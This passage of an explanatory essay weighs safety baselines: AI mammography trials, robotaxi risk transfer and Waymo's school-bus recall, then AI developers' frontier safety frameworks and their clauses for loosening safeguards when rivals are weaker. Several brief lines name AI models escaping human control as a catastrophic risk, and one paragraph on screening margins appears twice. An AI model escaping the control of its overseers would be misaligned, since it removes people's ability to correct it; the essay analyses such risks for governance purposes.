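The reply has a weakness, though, because the value of a statistical life comes from the choices of people who pay to reduce their own risk or accept money to bear it. A roofer who takes a dangerous job for higher wages has agreed to that trade. Even if the $14.2 million figure is accurate, the roofer's consent does not show that a company may endanger the roofer's neighbours and keep the money.

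### Savings are easier to count than harms

A company sees its lower wage bill within a month, but harm may take years to appear. The MASAI researchers published the reduction in workload in August 2023 and the effect on interval cancers only in 2026.

This delay biases decisions even when everyone is honest. Suppose the most likely outcome of deploying the $100 million system is 3 extra deaths a year, but there is a one-in-five chance that it has an undiscovered fault and will cause 25. A manager who uses the most likely figure sees a system well below the break-even point of 7. The expected number is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 25 = 7.4, so the system fails. The correct response is to include the unlikely outcomes in the estimate, which the trade-off rule already requires. In practice, people tend to leave out what they cannot measure, so a regulator should ask for the estimate of harm from somebody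 who doesn't benefit from the saving. (Including unlikely outcomes in this way becomes much harder when one of them is a catastrophe.)

Companies can also overestimate the savings. Single-pilot cruise turned out to offer airlines no clear financial benefit. The MASAI researchers counted readings but didn't measure the time saved. If a radiologist does 50 readings an hour, the AI saved about 970 hours, or six months of one radiologist's work. At $200 an hour, this comes to less than $4 per woman screened, so a licence costing more than that per woman would cancel the direct saving. Hernström and colleagues say studies of the system's cost-effectiveness are still under way.

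### Margins can suit the applicant

Whoever chooses the margin strongly influences which systems pass. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), for example, used a margin of 5% to compare Google's software with British radiologists. The software was well within that margin. It gave about 9 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women than the first radiologist did, and it caught 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the radiologist.

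The software was well within it. It gave about 9 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women than the first radiologist, and it caught 54% of cancers, compared with the radiologist's 44%.

The percentages can also mislead, because a smaller margin is not always stricter. *Annual versus less frequent mammographic surveillance in people* reports a trial, without AI, of whether women who have had breast cancer can safely have fewer mammograms. Its margin was 3%, applied to survival. About 98% of the women with yearly mammograms did not die of breast cancer within five years, so a fall of 3 percentage points would have more than doubled the deaths, from about 2% to 5%. In fact, the two groups did almost equally well. MASAI's margin was 20%, but it applied to a rare event and allowed about 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

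One way to check a margin is to calculate how many hours would be saved for each additional harm it allows. MASAI's AI saved about 18 hours of reading per 1,000 women, so at the edge of the margin the hospital would gain about 52 hours for each additional interval cancer. If one in ten of those cancers led to a death, the hospital would gain 520 hours per life lost, which is very hard to defend. American drivers gained 125,000 hours per life lost from the higher speed limit.

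In fairness to the researchers, a margin is the largest loss that a trial must rule out, and a system whose true loss was that large would have only about a 1 in 40 chance of passing. A stricter margin also requires a larger trial. With a margin of 10%, MASAI would have needed nearly four times as many women. The researchers fixed the margin before they saw any results, so they could not adjust it to fit them. When a company runs the trial, the regulator should set the margin and explain which benefit justifies it.

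### Where the savings go

As at the port, savings prevent harm elsewhere only if somebody uses them to improve safety. If a hospital uses the six months of radiologists' time it saves to examine women with lumps sooner, the AI may prevent deaths that no screening trial would record. Hernström and colleagues hope for something like this when they say the saving would free radiologists for more complex work.

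A supporter of the trade-off rule can reply that money has value even when nobody spends it on safety. Drivers who save ten minutes on a motorway benefit however they use the time, and lower taxes or cheaper scans also make people better off. The reply is fair if the organisation defends the system as a way to save money and compares the saving with the added deaths, valued at the full $14.2 million each. The organisation can't also count the lives that the money might have saved elsewhere as a benefit.

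If the organisation does rely on those lives, the regulator can make the spending a condition of approval. A hospital that promised faster appointments for women with symptoms could report its waiting times every year and go back to two readers if the times did not fall.

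## Who bears the risk and who gets the benefit

A hospital that saves money on screening can spend it on the same patients, but on a public road, the people who benefit from a machine are often not the people it endangers. Total deaths don't show this difference. Suppose a city of a million people has 100 road deaths a year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot. After driverless cars replace human drivers, 40 people a year die in cars and 30 on foot. Total deaths have fallen by 30%, but pedestrian deaths have risen by 50%. This is a *risk transfer*, a change that lowers one group's risk while raising another's.

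### Totals, groups and individuals

Anyone who looks only at the total will accept the change, because 30 fewer people die. Someone who weighs the deaths against each other would reject it only if they considered a pedestrian's death more than four times as bad as an occupant's.

According to Koopman and Widen, a 2020 European Commission ethics report held that no group may end up worse off. Britain's draft principles rule out only a "disproportionate" increase in any group's risk. The looser wording seems better. If replacing human drivers with automated ones cut deaths in cars by 40 but raised pedestrian deaths by one, the strict rule would still forbid it.

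The result also depends on how the analyst groups people. Koopman and Widen mention road workers, children, cyclists and people with darker skin, among others. A regulator should check many groups, because cameras may detect some of them less reliably, but checking more groups makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed and an analyst tests 20 separate groups, each with a 1-in-20 chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one group will appear worse off is 64%.

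A third approach is to limit the risk to any individual, as HSE does with its ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. In the city, the average resident's risk of dying on foot rises from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 33,000, which is well below the ceiling. But if 20,000 residents live along roads without pavements, and deaths among them rise from one a year to four, their risk rises to 1 in 5,000, twice the ceiling.

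Risks below the ceiling still need a justification. In *Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2013) proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This would explain why ordinary driving is acceptable, since most pedestrians benefit from it too.

By this test, the driverless cars are acceptable for most residents. For someone who rides and walks an average amount, they lower the yearly risk of dying in a car by 40 in a million and raise the risk of dying on foot by 10 in a million. Someone who walks an average amount is safer overall if they ride more than a quarter as much as the average person. A woman who never rides in a car bears only the added risk, so Hansson's test requires the city to offer her something in return.

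### Several requirements instead of one

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, want a self-driving car to meet several requirements at once, of which lower total harm is only one. Koopman borrows the idea of *satisficing* from Herbert Simon, who proposed setting a good-enough threshold for each requirement instead of maximising a single score. These are his main requirements, with examples of what each would rule out:

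| Requirement | What would fail it |
|---|---|
| No more total harm than comparable human driving | More deaths per mile |
| No risk transfer | Fewer deaths in cars but substantially more on foot |
| Competent defensive driving | Failing to brake for a driver who is visibly about to run a red light |
| Obedience to road rules, except for good reason | Rolling through stop signs |
| No known defects of the kind that lead to recalls | Driving into flood water |
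| No negligent behaviour | Driving that could cost a person their licence |

Koopman would also require companies to follow industry safety standards and not to increase harm across the transport system, for instance by drawing people off buses. Once a car meets every threshold, he sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

The requirements cover different failures. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The cars might have no specific defect that would justify a recall, yet the roads would be more dangerous than they are now. Koopman and Widen also describe a robotaxi fleet that other cars hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. More people get hurt, even though the driver behind is legally at fault each time.

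Koopman objects to a single score because it lets a safety gain for one group outweigh a loss for another. His thresholds don't entirely avoid this, since someone has to decide how large an increase in pedestrian deaths is "substantive". But they require that person to state the figure for pedestrians openly, whereas a total can hide it.

The negligence requirement is harder to apply to a fleet. Koopman and Widen point out that courts judge the particular case, so saving a thousand lives does not earn anyone a "coupon for one free homicide". That is a good argument for holding the company liable for a negligent crash, but a weaker one for keeping its cars off the road. A surgeon who negligently kills a patient is liable however many others she has saved, but nobody concludes that hospitals should stop operating. Waymo's fleet also drives as far in a week as about 14 British drivers do in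 their lifetimes. Any fleet that size will sometimes drive negligently, so the requirement has to be about how often that happens and whether the company corrects it.

### Ten thousand children

In his best-known argument, Koopman imagines that every car in America starts driving itself tomorrow and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings near schools, hit by speeding cars that have just run red lights. Koopman expects the public to care far more about the dead children than about the 30,000 lives saved, and he thinks this would be reasonable.

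The children's age does not fully explain why the outcome seems so bad. If each child loses 70 years of life, and the average victim today loses 40, the yearly loss still falls from 1.6 million years to 700,000. It probably matters more that the cars shift the danger to people who get little benefit from them, and that the fault is so specific. Engineers could surely make the cars stop at red lights near schools, or the company could keep them away from schools until the fault was fixed. The thought experiment is therefore a strong argument for demanding a repair, but it doesn't show that we should prefer human drivers if no repair were possible, since 30,000 more people would die each year with human drivers.

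Another of his examples can't be fixed so easily. In it, affluent people ride in robotaxis with no risk of death, while the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. Cars killed 7,522 American pedestrians in 2022, and tripling that gives about 22,600 deaths a year, a little over half of today's total road deaths. Far fewer people would die overall, but the victims would be people who can't afford the service. This would fail Hansson's test unless the pedestrians got something substantial in return.

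Supporters of the technology can reply that refusing such a gain also has victims. In the city of a million, keeping human drivers would save 10 pedestrians a year, but 40 more people in cars would die. Nobody could identify those 40, because when a human driver kills someone, it is rarely clear that a machine would have avoided the crash. A pedestrian killed by a robotaxi can be named in the newspaper, which makes that death more visible but no worse than the others.

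Koopman accepts part of this, writing that saving lives overall is good and that public acceptance may begin with cars that save somewhat fewer lives while meeting the other requirements. He doesn't say how many fewer, which is the crucial question. If the transfer of risk is small, the gain is large and nobody can find a way to prevent the transfer, it is hard to justify letting more people die instead. Usually, though, a regulator can also require a repair, a lower speed or a smaller service area.

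Waymo's injury record shows no such conflict so far. Its record with pedestrians is also much better than that of human drivers, and the Department for Transport quotes a figure of 82% fewer injury crashes with cyclists. Waymo has had more trouble meeting the requirements on road rules and known defects.

### School buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, after media reports that a Waymo vehicle had broken this rule, the road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

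Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA. It had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as buses. In September 2025 it widely deployed new software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the stop arm was still out, putting children at risk.

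Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It had updated every affected car by 17 November, and in December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Meanwhile, the Austin schools had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo believed its software fixes were sufficient, so it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

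The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, but several human drivers went past the bus. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

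In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the school-bus incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

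The car in Austin did not do badly compared with the drivers around it. A fair comparison would count how often human drivers and Waymo's cars pass a stopped bus, per bus encountered. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before it decided on the recall, but the filing doesn't include them, so outsiders can't use it to make the comparison. Even if Waymo's cars were better than human drivers, the fault would still be worth fixing, because a software change costs little and the fault could kill a child.

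Waymo has treated another defect more cautiously. In 2026 it recalled software that might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, the company restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. It could have done something similar around Austin's schools, for instance by avoiding streets with bus stops for a couple of hours a day. Some riders would have used human drivers during those hours, who have more crashes per mile, so a narrow restriction would have been better than a citywide halt.

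The defensive-driving requirement matters near schools too. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off time. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The law might well excuse a driver here, but Koopman would want to know whether the car had already slowed down because it was near a school.

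### Ambulances and fire engines

Robotaxi crash records omit some of the harm that robotaxis cause. If a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies on the way to hospital, the record won't include the death because there was no crash. Stopping may be safest for the robotaxi and its passengers but shift the danger to someone several streets away.

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases" and pointed out that human drivers can face fines or jail for impeding first responders. It demanded meetings with developers by the end of the month. The letter gives no incident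 count and no rate for human drivers, so it does not show whether driverless vehicles interfere more often than human drivers do.

Texas will require licences and emergency response plans for robotaxis, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). California police have been able to cite a company for its cars' violations since July 2026, but Asperin's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (2026) reports that the law sets no specific penalties.

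A second California law, SB 1246, deals with who is responsible for clearing stalled robotaxis. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, wrote for the state's cities that companies had no duty to send anyone when a car stalled, which could leave the job to local emergency crews. A company that employs few people to help its cars saves on wages, while firefighters lose time and people who need them wait longer. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected to an earlier version of the bill, which required one remote worker for every three vehicles and a technician on the scene within 10 minutes regardless of traffic. The objection to the ratio is reasonable, because a fleet that rarely needs help needs fewer remote workers. A time limit for clearing the road addresses the harm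 more directly than a staffing ratio does.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026), the law as passed allows fines of up to $10,000 when a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires remote and local support from 2028. A car that blocks an ambulance for two minutes would not incur this fine. The fine alone also wouldn't persuade a company to hire enough staff. Keeping one technician on duty day and night takes about five employees, who at $80,000 each would cost $400,000 a year, as much as 40 maximum fines. The duty to provide support will probably achieve more than the fine.

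### Consent

Crane C, which is cheaper but slightly more dangerous, presents the same problem. The port's owners save money while a dockworker gets hurt. The trade-off rule can approve C without requiring the owners to share any of the savings with the dockworkers. Consent, compensation and liability are three ways to fix this.

Consent is the most direct way to justify imposing a risk. A passenger who knows that a robotaxi is slightly more dangerous than a taxi, and takes it because it is cheaper, has little reason to complain. But a company cannot ask every pedestrian, and if it had to, one resident could veto every delivery van in the city. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, remarks that attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights are still only philosophical sketches. A vote would be practical, but if 60% of residents ride and 40% walk, the riders could vote to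 endanger the walkers.

The dockworkers have some say over the risk, because their union can study the figures, bargain and refuse. But a worker who would lose his job by refusing has not consented in any strong sense. Radiation protection faces a similar problem, because its standards can allow workers a higher dose than the public. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Ethical problems in radiation protection* recommends more caution about these higher limits for workers.

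### Compensation and liability

Compensation can begin before anyone gets hurt. The woman who walks an average amount and never rides has an added risk of death of 1 in 100,000 a year. At the official American value of $14.2 million per death, $142 a year would compensate her for that risk.

That assumes the estimate is right. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* observes that the chance of the experts being wrong may be a dominant part of the risk for non-experts. Suppose there is a 1-in-20 chance that the true increase is 50 times the estimate. The expected increase is then 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 500 = 34.5 deaths per million people instead of 10, and the payment should be about $490, most of it to cover the possibility of error.

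Reducing the same people's risk in some other way would often be better than compensating them with money. If safer crossings prevent one pedestrian death for every $5 million spent, the operator could offset all 10 additional deaths for $50 million a year. Paying every resident $142 would cost nearly three times as much and wouldn't make pedestrians any safer. With the crossings, the city would have 40 deaths in cars and 20 on foot, and pedestrians as a group would be no worse off.

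Liability requires a company to pay for harm after it happens. In principle, this makes the company apply the trade-off rule to its own decisions. Suppose that replacing foot couriers with delivery robots would save the operator $100 million a year and kill 10 people a year. If the operator must pay $14.2 million for each death, it would owe $142 million a year and lose money, so it keeps the couriers. If courts award each family only $2 million, it would owe $20 million a year, so it deploys the robots.

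Liability also leaves gaps, even when the awards are high. A machine can be slightly worse than people overall without doing anything in a particular crash that a court would call negligent. Koopman and Widen want the manufacturer to be liable for its software's driving as a human driver would be, which helps when a car runs a red light but not when a court would find no negligence. They note that some legal systems deny compensation to victims who were at least half to blame, and others to victims who were at all to blame. A pedestrian who steps out carelessly may therefore bear the whole loss, even if a better machine would have stopped. If a patient dies after their ambulance is delayed by two minutes, the family would struggle to prove that the delay was fatal. Making the operator pay for every death its machine causes, whoever was at fault, would close some of these gaps.

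Liability should not be enough to make a less safe system acceptable, because any company rich enough to pay damages could then endanger anyone it liked. Informed consent can make such a system acceptable when the people at risk are free to refuse. If bystanders are at risk, they must receive enough compensation to be better off in their own judgment, and there must be a limit on the risk to each person, since no payment makes up for a large chance of being killed.

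The port could come close to meeting these conditions by giving the dockworkers half of C's saving, letting them vote on the crane after seeing the accident figures, and accepting liability for every injury. The lorry drivers who collect the containers would have neither a vote nor a share, so the port should first spend some of the saving on keeping them out from under the crane.

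## Baselines for general-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model has no single predecessor to compare it with, unlike a port crane, which does one job. The same model may explain fractions to a child, write software for a bank, tell a parent whether a rash needs a doctor, and answer questions about bacteria from someone who hopes to poison people. In the first three cases it replaces a teacher, a programmer and a telephone nurse, but in the last it may not replace anyone.

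Established safety methods start from what a system is for. Ziosi and colleagues report that risk standards call for an organisation to state its system's intended use, and that the American standards agency NIST uses separate profiles for sectors such as finance and healthcare. A 2025 report on risk thresholds by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contrasts AI models with nuclear power, which has a clearly defined use. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise patients' notes can compare it with the doctors who write the summaries now. The model's developer can't make a comparison like this because it releases the model for every use, including uses nobody has thought of.

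Adding up the harms across all uses doesn't work well either, because it would require weighing harms as different as injuries and thefts against each other, and the totals would change as people found new uses. Developers' safety policies therefore concentrate on a few extreme harms, mainly biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Developers have no data on these harms comparable to crash records for cars, so their conclusions depend even more on the choice of baseline than carmakers' do.

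### Five possible baselines

Suppose researchers ask people with basic training in biology to attempt a laboratory task that matters for making a weapon. With help from a developer's new model, 20% succeed. The table compares this with hypothetical success rates for five other kinds of help.

| Baseline | Success rate | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and the internet, before modern AI | 5% | +15 points |
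| The developer's previous model | 12% | +8 points |
| One competitor's model | 15% | +5 points |
| The most helpful model already available | 18% | +2 points |
| A human expert acting as tutor | 40% | −20 points |

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call the first of these a *pre-AI* baseline. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, as in the fourth row. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. The developer in the example could announce that its model "adds little risk" based on the 2 points, and a reader who assumed a pre-AI baseline would badly misunderstand the claim.

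Some current policies name a date for their baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, places a model in a higher risk tier if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could replace scarce weapons experts, and compares them with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Unlike the 2021 baseline, the 2023 baseline leaves out whatever risk the early chatbots had added, because people could already use GPT-4 by the end of that year.

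The developer's previous model is the easiest baseline to use, because the developer can run any test on both models. As with any comparative rule, a new model can pass and still be too dangerous if its predecessor was.

Human performance is a sensible baseline when a model takes over a person's work, such as answering calls to a health line, but it is a poor baseline for misuse. Although the expert tutor in the table is twice as helpful as the model, there are few such experts, and nearly all would refuse to teach someone planning a poisoning. A model can talk to a million people at once, and its safeguards may fail for some of them.

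### What developers allow themselves

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit, studied the safety frameworks that thirteen AI developers had published. At least six of the developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to risk relative to competitors, some only implicitly. Amazon, for instance, asked whether a model gave more help than "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might include rival models.

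These clauses were fairly new. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. OpenAI's first framework had no such clause. By May 2025 both companies had given themselves more freedom to loosen their restrictions.

| Developer and date of policy | What it may do if a rival's safeguards are weaker | Whether benefits count |
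|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lower its own safeguards, under several conditions | Not among the factors its 2026 framework lists for accepting remaining risk |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Go ahead partly because its own share of the risk is small | Yes, for every risk report |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Lower its security if similar public models have weaker security | Yes, when deciding whether to release a model for download |
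| Meta, February 2025 | Treat a model as less than critical if the disaster could happen without it | Yes, for models below the critical level |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed clause. It allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and the adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described this framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

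Anthropic has changed its policy the most since GovAI's study. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The version that Williams and colleagues read allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy to separate what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to doing alone. The rewrite dropped the commitment to pause, so the old exception is largely unnecessary.

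In return, Anthropic has agreed to publish a risk report every three to six months, estimate the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and say whether the benefits justify that risk. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic justifies its decision partly by its small share of that risk, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to push for regulation. When that argument plays a major role in a decision, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company.

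In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had dropped its commitment not to release potentially unsafe models even if someone else did so first. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by a supporter inside the company, replies that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. Both are right, because the old promise was weaker than it sounded, but Anthropic would have had to retreat publicly to break it. Under the new policy, the company can proceed after writing a good enough explanation.

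A company also may not do everything its policy allows. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A company that reasons about relative risk can still choose to stop, but it can also choose to start again, and outsiders have few commitments to hold it to. California now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, but a clause that leaves the decision to the company is hard to violate.

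### The argument for weaker safeguards

Anthropic's old clause and OpenAI's present one rest on roughly the same argument:

1. A rival has released a model about as capable as ours.
2. Its safeguards are weaker than ours.
3. Anyone our safeguards stop can use the rival's model instead.
4. Relaxing our safeguards would therefore add little risk.

The third premise, which companies usually leave unstated, is the most likely to fail, but the first two are also weaker than they seem.

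Developers have trouble measuring even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test scores, which the rival may have obtained by a different method or exaggerated. A company that wants to relax its safeguards needs only one rival model above the danger threshold to justify doing so, and a false alarm becomes more likely with each model it examines. If five models are all below the threshold and the company has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 41%.

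Safeguards are even harder to compare. A developer may have filtered dangerous material out of the training data, trained the model to refuse, or added a second program to block suspicious questions, and someone who only chats with the model can't tell which. Developers also keep some safeguards secret so that attackers can't study them. Williams and colleagues therefore worry that a company will underestimate its rival's protections. But they note that companies have sometimes collaborated on evaluations, so a company that wants to use the clause could ask its rival for similar access, though the rival may see no reason to help a competitor save money.

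The third premise holds only if people with bad intentions know that the rival's model can help them and can switch to it. Suppose 100 people try to misuse the best-known model, its safeguards stop all of them, and 40 then find the rival's less familiar model and get it working. If the company drops its safeguards because the rival's model is available anyway, the number who get help rises from 40 to 100.

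Even attackers who already use the rival's model may gain from a second one. If the rival's model is better at planning an attack and the company's is better at writing the code, relaxing the company's safeguards gives these attackers better help with the code. Two models with the same score on a general test can differ in this way.

The third premise is irrelevant to accidents, because a person who gets dangerous health advice from a chatbot wasn't looking for it. A rival's bad answers therefore don't reduce the number a company's own model gives. Suppose the company's model gives dangerous health advice once per million conversations and has 300 million conversations a day, while a rival's gives it twice per million and has 100 million. The company's model gives 300 dangerous answers a day and the rival's gives 200. If the company relaxes its safeguards to match the rival's, its own count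 rises to 600 and the total rises from 500 to 800.

A similar problem arises with models that might escape human control. Williams and colleagues point out that if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, a second could double it. (With independent risks the exact figure is 1.99%. If both models would fail for the same reason, the second adds less, but escaped models might also help each other.)

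The argument is therefore most convincing for skilled attackers who know the alternatives and can easily switch, because one company's safeguards may make little difference to them. A company that wants to rely on this argument should have to show that such attackers account for most of the risk, and it should not use the argument to relax its protections against bad medical advice.

### When every company points at another

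Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models. If both have strong safeguards, the chance of a terrible attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. If either has weak safeguards, attackers use that company's model and the chance is 3 in 1,000. If both have weak safeguards, neither company can reduce the risk by strengthening its own, because attackers could still use the other's model. The marginal risk from each company's weak safeguards is therefore zero, but together they triple the chance of an attack.

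Meta's test has this problem built in. As Williams and colleagues quote it, a model reaches the critical level only if a disaster "would not occur without this particular model". If two models could each make the disaster possible, neither meets that description. (It is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.)

Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of someone who worked in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, and AI developers might face similar claims, especially if they had recognised a risk and then removed the protection against it. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

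The airline's case is easier, though, because an airline that keeps its high standards protects its own passengers whatever its competitors do. A safeguard against weapons helps only if it stops the attack, and the companies are right that one developer acting alone may not be able to stop it. Anthropic worries that a careful developer that pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses its chance to do safety research on advanced models. This is a serious worry, but Anthropic also earns money by not pausing, so its argument deserves more scrutiny than the same argument from someone with nothing to gain.

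A better answer is to make promises that take effect when others join in. Anthropic does this for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Its promise applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and delay its own models until it can. It will also delay them if it is clearly in the lead and cannot yet make such a case itself. In the example with two companies, the chance of attack would return to 1 in 1,000 if both made promises like this. But each company has to be able to see that the other is keeping its promise, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information it needs.

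OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is a weaker commitment. It keeps OpenAI from becoming the worst developer, but that is a low standard if the worst developer has almost no safeguards. If several companies follow the same rule, one reckless newcomer can lead them all to reduce their safeguards to just above its own.

### How small increases add up

A baseline that includes today's models rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. Suppose each new model may be up to 10% riskier than the most dangerous model already available, and developers use the whole allowance. After seven releases, the risk is

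1.1⁷ = 1.95

times what it was at the start. Nobody has broken the rule, and the risk has nearly doubled. Unlike an organisation that keeps replacing its own system, no single developer controls every step. Seven companies could release one model each, and all seven releases could come in the same few months.

Lowering the permitted increase in risk per release to 5% is not enough if developers then release twice as often, because 14 releases would still multiply the risk by 1.98. A fixed baseline limits the total increase. If no model may be more than 1.5 times as risky as the original, and each release is 10% riskier than the last, the fourth release passes at 1.46 times the original risk and the fifth fails at 1.61.

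The Frontier Model Forum, whose members included all six companies in GovAI's list when it wrote its report, calls the problem "risk creep". It also objects to fixed baselines, because a developer that keeps to one may fall behind competitors that don't, and because the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Those changes can raise or lower the risk. If each release raises the risk by 10%, but hospitals, software firms and laboratories improve their defences enough to cut it by 10% before the next release, the risk falls slightly each time (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). The risk doesn't have to compound, but somebody has to check whether the defences are keeping up.

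Few developers have said how much risk is too much. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%, for an earlier Anthropic policy. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. If a developer's first release was acceptable and its seventh is nearly twice as risky, nobody can tell from such a policy whether the developer has exceeded its own limit.

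Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about what contributes to the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Stating the baseline takes almost no effort. A developer could report two figures for every test, such as the 15 and 2 points in the first table. The smaller figure estimates the change from this release, and the larger one estimates the total change since AI models arrived.

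### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU has tried to keep the convenience of a relative baseline while preventing that baseline from drifting. Developers can sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Under the code, a developer may do less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. For example, the developer need not bring in independent evaluators for the risk in question.

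A reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the code came out, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment and its risks were found acceptable.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards.
3. There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The developer then has to compare the new model with the baseline model. The new model must not create any materially different way for the harm to happen. It must score no higher than the baseline on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no change in its design or safeguards that would be likely to add risk.

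Unlike most parity rules, this one includes a check on the baseline. A developer that has fully assessed one model can't use the shortcut to release another that is 10% riskier, so it can't raise the risk step by step through a series of such releases. It also can't use the shortcut for a chain of models that are each compared only with the one before, because a model released after the code can serve as a reference only once it has had a full assessment of its own.

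The second condition also addresses much of the problem with using rivals' models. The code assumes that developers know enough about their own models, but to use a competitor's model as a reference, a developer would need information that competitors rarely share. So most reference models will probably be the developer's own.

The allowance for older models is the weak point, because being on the market is not much evidence of safety. The third condition helps a little. The allowance also matters less each year, because a new leading model will usually score higher than any model released before July 2025 and so fail the comparison.

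The code is less strict about theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers normally have to protect these, but Williams and colleagues read the code as allowing developers to compare their model with openly available ones when deciding how much protection it needs. This makes sense, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one he can download. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers may also use competitors' models to justify weaker safeguards against misuse.

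### Open-weight models

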